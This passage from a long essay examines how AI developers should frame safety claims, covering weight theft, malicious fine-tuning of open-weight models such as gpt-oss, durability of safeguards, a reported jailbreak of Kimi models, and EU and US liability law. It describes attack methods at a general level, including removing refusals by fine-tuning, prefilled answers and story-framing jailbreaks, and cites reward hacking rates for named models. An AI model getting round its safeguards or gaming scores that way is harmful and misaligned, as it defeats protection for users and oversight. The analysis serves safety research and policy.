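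A developer could correctly answer that the dangerous ability was in the weights all along, but that makes the decision to hand over the weights more important. Chen makes a similar point in a footnote about films in which the hero sneaks into the enemy's base and turns off the shields. He places the flaw in whatever was supposed to protect the switch, not in the shields. For a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, that protection is the developer's security. Publishing the weights removes it and lets anyone change the model.

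Even in software, a flaw may be worth fixing when the demonstrated attack falls outside the rules. Microsoft's *Resolving security issues sometimes involves its own degree of managing people's egos* (2019) describes a report whose demonstration needed administrator rights. The engineers found no way to carry out the attack without those rights, but they weren't confident that none existed, so they fixed the problem.

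### Closed models and stolen weights

Outsiders can modify a closed model's weights only if they steal them or someone leaks them. For any particular thief,

P(unrestricted copy) = P(theft) × P(safeguards removed | theft)

Refusal training does little to reduce the chance that someone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards. OpenAI's researchers removed nearly all refusals from one of the company's own models without much loss of ability, and a skilled thief could presumably do the same. Suppose the chance of theft is 2% and the thief is certain to remove the safeguards. If better training cut the thief's chance of success to 90%, the total risk would fall only from 2% to 1.8%. Halving the chance of theft instead would reduce the total risk to 1%.

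The developer of a closed model therefore needs two safety claims, a behaviour claim about what people can get from the hosted product and a security claim about who can steal the weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* makes the same division, with "deployment measures" against misuse and "security controls" against theft. Someone who stole the weights behind Claude Fable 5 would have the abilities of Mythos 5 without the classifiers, and the results of Anthropic's bug bounty would not measure how likely that theft was.

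A security claim needs its own threat model. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. Anthropic said at the time that it had not determined whether the model required this standard but could not rule it out. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes the policy's test, which is whether the company is "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy covers

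- hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups
- terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams
- the company's own employees
- state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques and no novel chain of attacks.

The standard does not cover some insiders, or a state that designs a new attack specifically for Anthropic. According to its change log, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" until 14 May 2025. A revision on that date excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic activated the standard for Claude Opus 4 later that month.

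Anthropic published this restriction before any known theft, so a theft by an engineer working for a foreign government would not refute the claim. But the revision weakened the claim just before the company began to rely on it. The scope of the exclusion is also unclear. The standard covers employees in general, yet many employees at an AI company have considerable technical skill, and Anthropic promises in the policy only to reduce "basic insider risk". A dishonest engineer might count as a basic or a sophisticated insider, depending on how Anthropic defines "sophisticated".

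The LessWrong post argues that Anthropic probably does not meet even this limited standard. Outsiders can't easily check, because the evidence concerns the company's internal security and much of it would also help a thief. An independent auditor could examine the evidence and publish only the conclusion. The auditor would still need definitions of "highly protected" and "most attackers", because without them two honest auditors might reach opposite conclusions.

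The excluded attackers are a real threat. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI and Anthropic are recruiting from the intelligence services to deal with foreign spies. In the same article, the chief executive of Strider, an intelligence company, says that states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. A threat model that omits such attackers may accurately describe what a company can stop, but they are among those with the most to gain from the weights.

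In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic set ASL-3 security as the minimum for a model that could greatly speed up AI research, and wrote that it expected to require a standard that would protect against state-level adversaries. It has revised the policy several times since, including in 2026, so critics should judge later models by the later text. They should also ask whether the company can now stop the attackers that the old standard excluded, since hiring intelligence officers does not by itself show that it can.

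### Open-weight models

Modifying a model does not require a break-in if the developer has published its weights. People choose open-weight models partly because they can adapt them, for example to a specialised task or another language. Modification is therefore an intended use, and the developer should expect some people to remove the model's refusals.

The developer can still make an accurate claim about the version it published. That claim is useful to a company that plans to host the model unchanged and wants it to behave well with customers. It is much less useful to a government worried about terrorism, because a terrorist has no reason to keep the model's refusals.

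Nobody screens what people train a downloaded model on, so the developer can't rely on the kind of claim that works for a fine-tuning service, which covers the service together with its checks. A claim about misuse after release has to be about the weights themselves, and it has to allow for changes to them.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to support such a claim in August 2025, when it released the open-weight model gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated harm by how often the model refused unsafe requests. Such tests examine only the released version, but determined attackers may use a modified one. The researchers therefore attacked their own model, using what they call malicious fine-tuning.

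The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and at least a million dollars for computing. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. The researchers used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software and focused on the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 120 billion parameters.

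First, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and with a little tuning it kept its scores on general tests. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on specialist data and gave it a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 competition-style hacking puzzles, with access to common tools.

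A refusal rate reveals little about a model's ability. For example, on a biology test that asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the approximate human expert baseline of 20%. Some of this gain came from new training and some from abilities that the refusals had hidden.

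The researchers compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below the "High" capability level in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches High in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, beyond the help they could otherwise get. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. It was also still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On four tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average.

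Wallace and colleagues also compared the altered gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. It was generally the most capable of them in biology, though often by a small margin. In SecureBio's tests, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser. They concluded that the release might add a little to what people could do with open-weight models but would not significantly advance it.

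The cybersecurity training made little difference. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. In simulated networks, where a model has to complete a whole attack, none of the models succeeded without hints. The original gpt-oss never refused in these tests, so there were no refusals for the training to remove. The model struggled mostly because of general weaknesses at long tasks, such as managing time poorly and giving up on good ideas too early.

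According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability in either field, even after this training. This claim is much more useful than a claim that the model has a high refusal rate, because to refute it an attacker would have to show that a modified copy gives a novice meaningful help, not just that it answers.

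### How far the gpt-oss result goes

Call the released weights θ and let m be a way of modifying them. K measures how capable the modified model is at a dangerous task, C is the attacker's budget and T is the threshold for serious danger. The claim is then that

K(m(θ)) < T for every m that costs at most C

OpenAI tried a limited number of modifications, so others might obtain a higher score within the same budget. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed the model's maximum ability. Their training data was fairly small and did not cover every relevant skill, their tools were simple, and they did not try to restore the biological texts that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. Most of their tests were harmless substitutes for parts of a dangerous task, and some had wide margins of error.

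The researchers fine-tuned only gpt-oss, not the other open-weight models they compared it with. Those models might have improved with the same treatment, so the study probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead. This strengthens the conclusion that the release added little, but not the conclusion that gpt-oss was below High, which depends on how well OpenAI trained and tested its own model.

OpenAI's use of o3 as a reference also needs care because o3 ran on OpenAI's servers, where the company could monitor users and close accounts. A score below o3's helps to show that gpt-oss lacked High capability, but the same ability is riskier in a file that anyone can download. Wallace and colleagues partly recognise this problem, saying they gave more weight to the difference from existing technology because a developer can do so little after an open release. Developers might also do well to set a lower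 capability threshold for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

Open weights also let an attacker retry without limit. The researchers estimated from the available scores that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles at least once. They thought this many attempts might deter an attacker trying to avoid notice on a live system, but would be feasible for a well-funded group using its own computers to look for flaws in open-source code. The success rate of a single attempt therefore greatly understates the danger from such a group.

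The result may also go out of date. The weights of gpt-oss will not change, but training methods and tools will improve, and other models may supply better training data. A modification that cost more than C in August 2025 may cost much less two years later. The developer can't withdraw the copies if its claim becomes false, so it should leave a wide margin below the threshold and date the claim.

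The claim that a model "adds little to existing models" can be true of every release while the total danger grows. If ten developers in turn each release a model two points more capable than the last, the tenth is 20 points above the starting point. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal (added) risk. Capability gain has the same weakness as a measure of how serious a jailbreak is.

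### Can safeguards survive modification?

Some researchers have tried to make refusals, or the removal of dangerous knowledge, survive further training. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined such methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to an attack could defeat defences that had seemed durable in their inventors' tests. They concluded that such tests are easily misleading, and advised researchers to limit their claims to precisely defined attackers.

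The lesson applies to any developer who says its safeguards are tamper-resistant. A defence that survives one fine-tuning recipe may still fail against another, and an attacker can try hundreds in private and keep the one that works. The developer should therefore invite independent teams to try their own methods, and should publish each team's budget.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning dangerous knowledge. They filtered out texts on subjects that could help someone make a biological weapon, then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. When they tried to teach the missing knowledge back, the filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards could. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated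 abilities.

This is encouraging evidence that a safeguard can survive more than a quick attempt to remove it, though only in fairly small models. The study also found that the filtered models could still use the dangerous knowledge they lacked when somebody supplied it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. A developer who claims that a model lacks an ability should therefore test the model with a browser and relevant documents. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with a browser.

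OpenAI's experience suggests that mild filtering isn't enough. For gpt-oss, it filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. To check whether the halving had helped, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. After they had trained both models to stop refusing, the two did about equally well on biology tests. Half of a large collection may still teach a model most of what the whole would, so saying that the training data was filtered can't replace testing the result.

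Filtering is also harder to use in cybersecurity, because a model that knew too little to exploit flaws would be worse at repairing them. For such abilities, developers may have to either keep the weights closed or accept that anyone can use what the model can do.

### From "it refuses" to "it can't"

The possible claims about an open-weight model differ in what would refute them and in the evidence they need.

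| Claim | What would refute it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The released version refuses harmful requests | Harmful answers from an unmodified copy, above the stated rate | Tests with ordinary requests and with jailbreaks |
| It still refuses after modification within a stated budget | A copy modified within that budget that complies | Many attempts by independent teams to remove the refusals |
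| It lacks a dangerous ability even after modification within that budget | A copy modified within that budget that reaches the danger threshold | Training for the dangerous task, with tools, and tests against experts or on realistic tasks |
| It adds little to what attackers already have | A modified copy that clearly exceeds other available models | The same effort to modify the competing models |

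A developer can support the first claim with a few days of automated testing. Supporting the third requires people who know how to train models and people who understand the weapon or attack in question, and they must try to make the most dangerous version of the model they can. A small developer may not be able to afford this. A developer without this evidence should make only the first claim and say that it does not know what a modified copy could do.

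The third claim also becomes harder to make as models improve. By OpenAI's account, it held for gpt-oss because the model was not capable enough to be very dangerous. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach High capability if progress continued at a similar rate. A developer would then need either a safeguard that survives modification or a society better prepared for attacks.

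### Moonshot's reply to Mindgard

In September 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot defended its open-weight Kimi models with the first kind of claim. According to *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), a bdnews24 article based on a BBC report, the security company Mindgard found in July that complex instructions could get two models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, to give advice on biological weapons and assassinations. Once jailbroken, the models also gave unprompted recommendations on other harmful subjects.

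Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again a week later, but says Moonshot made contact only after the BBC approached the company in September. Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny and was in discussion with Mindgard, and it began an internal review. In an email to Mindgard, Moonshot said its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal testing.

This reply doesn't contradict the finding. A model can refuse 99% of direct requests and still answer nearly all of the same requests after a particular jailbreak. Moonshot would need to say which requests it tested, whether the tests included jailbreaks and how high the rate was. It also can't answer Mindgard with the administrator argument, because the attack used instructions and didn't require changing the weights.

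Mindgard's evidence is also limited because, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*, the researchers did not establish whether the advice would work. They showed that the models' refusals can fail, which counts against a claim that the models refuse, but not that Kimi can give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. Testing that would require modifying Kimi and evaluating it as OpenAI did gpt-oss, and a high refusal rate would not affect the result.

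Other tests found weaknesses that did not depend on altered weights. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan's 2026 tracker found open-weight models generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. Models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst at reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes to get a good score without completing the task. The closed models Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also cheated, in 50.9% and 62.8% of cases respectively. Publishing the weights is therefore not the only reason for poor behaviour, and an open-weight developer can improve the version it releases even if it can't control how others modify it.

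If Moonshot trains its models to resist Mindgard's jailbreak, it can protect people who use its own service or download the new version, but it can't fix copies people have already downloaded. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, and Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey both called for more effort to identify and prosecute people who misuse AI. That will be harder when the person runs a downloaded copy, because the developer has no record of the conversation to give to the police.

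## What misuse does the law expect a developer to foresee?

A jailbreak can lead to a fine or a lawsuit even if it falls outside everything the developer promised. Many product safety and liability rules require a maker to plan for uses it did not intend and may even have forbidden. Other laws apply to the safety claim itself and penalise companies that mislead people about how safe a product is.

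### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The European Union's AI Act defines both ideas. *Article 3* defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. The provider is normally the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. It can't set the purpose through its terms of service alone, because the definition also refers to "promotional or sales materials and statements". If a company's terms limit a chatbot to adults but its advertisements show schoolchildren using it, the company would have trouble arguing that it never intended children to use it.

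"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The test is what people can be expected to do, regardless of what the provider's terms allow.

The law firm White & Case objects in its *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) that the definition doesn't explain whose intention counts. The definition of intended purpose largely answers this, since it refers to the provider. It is less clear how predictable a misuse must be. Once someone has posted a jailbreak online, anyone can foresee that others will copy it. A developer can also easily foresee that somebody will find a new technique, though nobody can foresee its details.

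The term matters most in the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers of these systems must assess the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, lawmakers have postponed the rules for many of these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

A general chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system, and its provider can try to keep it that way. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, reported that some providers were already excluding high-risk uses in their usage policies to reduce their legal exposure. CEE Legal Matters' article of the same name describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to use its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, and an employer does so anyway. In this case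 the maker's stated purpose does shift responsibility to the employer, which may become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties.

### Adversarial testing and the Code of Practice

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* places separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. They must also assess and reduce risks that may stem from the model's use, according to the text reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. The definition of systemic risk covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on matters such as public health and security, and makes no exception for harm by users who break the provider's rules.

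Article 55 does not specify how strong an attack the safeguards must withstand. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Companies can voluntarily sign the Code as a way to show that they comply. Its Safety and Security chapter calls for safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking. It also says that developers should take into account how they release and distribute the model. A company that sells fine-tuning or publishes its weights therefore has to consider fine-tuning attacks.

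"Sufficiently robust" still doesn't specify an attacker's effort or success rate, so a single jailbreak rarely shows whether a signatory has met its commitment. The chapter is stricter about testing. Evaluators should try to elicit a model's abilities about as well as realistic attackers could, much as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned gpt-oss to be dangerous. A developer that sold prefilling but never tested prefilled attacks would be in a much weaker position than one that tested them, fixed the problems it found and missed one attack.

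According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, these duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding information, evaluating models, requiring providers to reduce risks, and restricting or withdrawing models. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

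### Who is the provider of a modified model?

The preamble to the AI Act says that fine-tuning can turn one general-purpose model into a new one. White & Case complained in May 2025 that nobody could tell how much fine-tuning this takes. In guidelines published that July, the Commission answered that, as a rule of thumb, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

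Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing power than that. Suppose a developer trained a model on 2 trillion tokens, and an attacker fine-tunes it on 100 harmful examples of 500 tokens each, going through them five times, for a total of 250,000 tokens. Computing power is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so the modification used about one eight-millionth of the original computing power. The attacker therefore hasn't become the provider of a new model, even though the copy may answer almost any request.

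The threshold is simple to apply, and it spares thousands of small companies that adapt models for harmless purposes from taking on a provider's duties. But it measures the computing power used to change a model, not the effect of the change on safety. A developer of open weights may be right, in ordinary language, that an altered copy is a different model, but under these guidelines there would usually be no new provider to take over the developer's duties. The developer's duty to assess the risks of the model's use presumably covers the risk that people will make such copies.

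### Misuse and alteration in US product liability

In the United States, people injured by a defective product can sue its maker, claiming that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable danger or that the maker failed to warn them. The law varies by state, but makers generally can't escape such claims by showing that the injury happened outside the product's intended use.

In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a driver claimed that the design of his car's steering assembly had worsened his injuries in a head-on collision. General Motors replied that its cars were not made for collisions. A federal appeals court held that collisions were foreseeable whether or not the company intended them, so the company had to take reasonable care to limit the injuries they cause. The court did not require a crash-proof car. Likewise, the law could hold a developer liable for weak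 safeguards without requiring it to prevent every jailbreak.

A maker can still raise misuse or modification as a defence. Under California's standard jury instructions, the maker must prove that the misuse or modification was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable, and should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. Jailbreaks would seldom meet that test, because developers run contests to find them.

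New York's courts are more lenient toward manufacturers when someone has altered the product. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker was hurt. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer did not have to design safety features that were impossible to remove. But in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), where a shop had taken the guard off a meat grinder, the same court held that the manufacturer could still have a duty to warn people about using the grinder without it.

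Refusal training resembles such a guard. By analogy, a developer of open weights might not be liable for a model's design just because people can train away its refusals, but might have to warn businesses what a modified copy could do. The analogy is weaker for crime victims, because no warning would reach them.

### Is a chatbot a product?

These rules apply only to products, and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT isn't one. In October 2026, the company asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI also argued that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information.

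Character Technologies, which runs a service for chatting with fictional characters, had made a similar argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) quotes the company's position that product liability law "does not apply to a service like C.AI". Commentators disagree about what the judge decided in May 2025. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that she treated the chatbot as a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says that the question remained open. The accounts differ because her order treated the app as a product only so far as the claims concerned defects in its design, not ideas or expressions within it. The case settled before anyone tested that distinction at trial.

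In a jailbreak, the harmful answer is expression, but the classifier that should have blocked it is part of the design, so plaintiffs have good reason to sue over the classifier. Mondaq notes that courts in social media cases have also distinguished claims about a platform's own design from claims about what other people posted, and that federal law bars the latter.

If a court decides that a chatbot is a service, its developer can still be liable for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a user's crime does not excuse the developer if the developer's conduct was negligent because that crime was likely. OpenAI's argument about factual information is much stronger when the facts were available to anyone, since the same crime could then have happened without the chatbot.

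### The EU's new liability directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the maker presents the product and how people can reasonably be expected to use it. According to the preamble, expected use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the foreseeable behaviour of children.

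The maker can't exclude this liability by contract. It also can't reduce its liability because a third party contributed to the harm, for example by exploiting a security weakness in a defective product. That rule matters for prompt injection by a third party. But a court can reduce or refuse compensation if the victim is partly at fault.

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then supplies it to others also counts as a manufacturer. That could include a company that removes the refusals from an open-weight model and sells access to the result. The company could have to compensate injured people even if it used far too little computing power to become a provider under the AI Act, and so did not have to run safety tests for the Commission. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, so some open-weight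 models may be exempt.

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health. By contrast, Mondaq reports that a US federal court dismissed claims about gambling addiction because New York law requires a physical injury.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

The main American case on misuse of a chatbot concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. He began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the parents allege the company designed a defective product, put profits ahead of children's safety and failed to warn parents about known dangers. They say the chatbot gave their son information about suicide and encouraged him.

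The complaint also concerns OpenAI's monitoring. *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, a commentary by Orlins that strongly supports the family, reports the allegation that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the teenager's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, and that the conversations continued. If this is true, the systems detected the danger but no effective response followed. That would be more serious than one bad answer, because developers rely on monitoring to catch what refusals miss. The chat logs are under seal, so outsiders can't check what each side has left out.

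OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the user's death. In its November 2025 answer, it attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the chatbot. OpenAI's terms forbade users to ask about self-harm and told them not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth. OpenAI also said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that he told the chatbot that people around him had ignored his requests for help. According to Orlins, OpenAI added that he was under 18 and lacked parental consent, that the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times, and that he got past its safety measures by saying he was building a character for a story.

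The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called this response disturbing. He said OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

OpenAI lists several different kinds of use as if they were alike. A use can be unauthorised and unintended but still foreseeable, and foreseeability matters most under California's misuse defence. OpenAI's rule against discussing self-harm and the chatbot's referrals to crisis services both suggest that OpenAI expected some users to raise the subject. But defendants often list every possible defence in an early filing, so the wording doesn't show which argument OpenAI will rely on at trial.

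The referrals also help OpenAI because they are evidence that it took precautions. A court would have to decide whether those precautions were reasonable for a teenager who kept returning to the subject, and whether the chatbot's answers were a substantial cause of his death, which a failed safeguard alone does not prove.

In January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Coordination lets one judge manage the issues the cases share, but it doesn't decide who is right. By 1 December, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 suits before him, and whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still a central question, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*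 (2026).

OpenAI's arguments about Adam Raine won't apply to all of these cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths described in the lawyers' request for coordination, and three of the dead were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48. In the newest suit, the family of a 15-year-old from Lebanon alleges that ChatGPT raised dark philosophical ideas unprompted. If so, OpenAI could hardly argue that he had to bypass a safeguard to get them.

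### A vulnerable user is not an attacker

A chatbot's safeguards on self-harm are meant to protect users such as a teenager in crisis, so the teenager getting round them is part of the danger that the developer set out to prevent. Saying that a request is for a story is a well-known way to get past refusals, and a security team might record it as a jailbreak. But a threat model describes someone the safeguards are meant to stop in order to protect others, and that description doesn't fit the teenager.

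The rules for medicine bottles are an example of how to state a safety claim for such people. US regulators assume that children will try to open child-resistant packaging. Testers give the package to young children for five minutes, show them how it opens, and let them try for another five. At least 85% of the children must fail to open it before the demonstration, and at least 80% must fail over the whole test. Most older adults must still be able to open it. The manufacturer can't exclude a child who opens the package on the grounds that the child used it improperly.

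A developer could test protections for distressed users in a similar way, with long conversations in which the user rephrases a request, invents a reason for it or insists that nothing is wrong. The tests need to reflect what somebody in that state might try over several weeks, perhaps with great persistence but little technical skill. Parents would learn almost nothing about this risk from a test in which professionals tried to get weapon instructions.

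Some failures require no workaround. Oregon's suit against OpenAI, filed on 17 November 2026, cites a test of ChatGPT for Teens by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families. Given more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response, the chatbot offered no resource a quarter of the time, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). Misuse would not explain this result, though OpenAI can dispute how the testers chose or judged the prompts.

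### California's rule on false statements

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers what developers of the most advanced models say about catastrophic risk. Mainly, it bars them from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*).

The rule covers only catastrophic risks. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. A false statement about how a chatbot treats suicidal teenagers would fall outside the rule.

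The California Assembly's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025) describes two late changes that narrowed the bill further. Information from a model doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if a public source already offers it in substantially the same form, which resembles the developers' own argument about capability gain. The rule also exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that tested its safeguards properly and reported their strength honestly would therefore not break the law merely because somebody later found a universal jailbreak. The exemption would not protect a company that already knew of one and said there were none. According to the same analysis, lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

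A reader's comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the rule gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, since they can't make a false statement if they say nothing. The objection has some merit for interviews and blog posts, but SB 53 also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model.

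SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. According to Mayer Brown's summary (2025), these include harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control that injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, but only outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. A jailbreak that has hurt nobody usually won't qualify, so the public can't rely on these reports to learn how often safeguards fail.

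### Deception law and the FTC inquiry

Consumer-protection law covers a much wider range of safety claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it nationally, set out its test for deception in 1983. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. If a company aims its advertising at a particular group, such as teenagers, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

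A literally true statement can fail this test. A company could mislead customers if it reported that testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours but left out that another team had found one in an afternoon. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 did disclose that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, so it is harder to argue that its claim misled by omission.

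The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The inquiry began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that it concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers. In October, the agency subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents about security incidents, safeguards and some of their marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Investigators could compare what the companies knew with what they told customers. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, noted at the start of October that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation.

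Eight states filed suits against OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it misled users into believing it had tested ChatGPT adequately and that the dangers to teenagers were foreseeable, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states share the same lawyers and that large parts of the complaints are identical, so the suits do not represent eight independent judgments. Texas has sued separately under its deceptive trade practices law, alleging that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable without adequate guardrails, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*.

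The eight states want penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that "no system is perfect" and that the company would keep improving its protections, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). That statement does not seem misleading, but the states' case depends on what OpenAI told customers before the states sued.

### A broad claim and a narrow one

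Suppose two developers sell the same chatbot. One advertises it as "safe for everyone". The other claims only that no one who can only type prompts into its hosted product will get instructions for a biological weapon within ten hours. A distressed teenager gets past the refusals by presenting a request as part of a story, and comes to harm. An expert gets weapon instructions by prefilling an answer through the developer's API.

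| Rule | "Safe for everyone" | The ten-hour claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | The developer must test for and reduce systemic risks, including those from prefilling | The same duty applies |
| Product liability | The advertising raises the safety that customers can expect | The teenager's family can still sue over the design |
| SB 53 | Too vague to test easily, but misleading if the developer knew of a way to get weapon instructions | True despite the prefilled answer, unless the wording hides a known danger |
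| Deception law | The teenager's case is evidence that the claim was false | Neither case contradicts it, provided the advertising implied nothing broader |

The narrow claim protects the second developer well under the laws about statements but hardly at all under the laws about products. Whether a design is defective depends on what the developer could foresee and prevent, so a danger can count against the developer even if the claim never mentioned it.

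If the second developer states that its claim excludes prefilling, a lawyer for someone hurt by a prefilled attack will cite the exclusion as proof that the developer knew about the danger and sold the feature anyway. Vague language, which some companies may consider safer, exposes them to liability under deception law, and their test results and emails would probably still reveal what they knew. The exclusion can also warn businesses that build on the model, although American courts often don't accept a warning as a substitute for a safer design that the maker could reasonably have used.

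## What does an attack outside the claim still show about the model?

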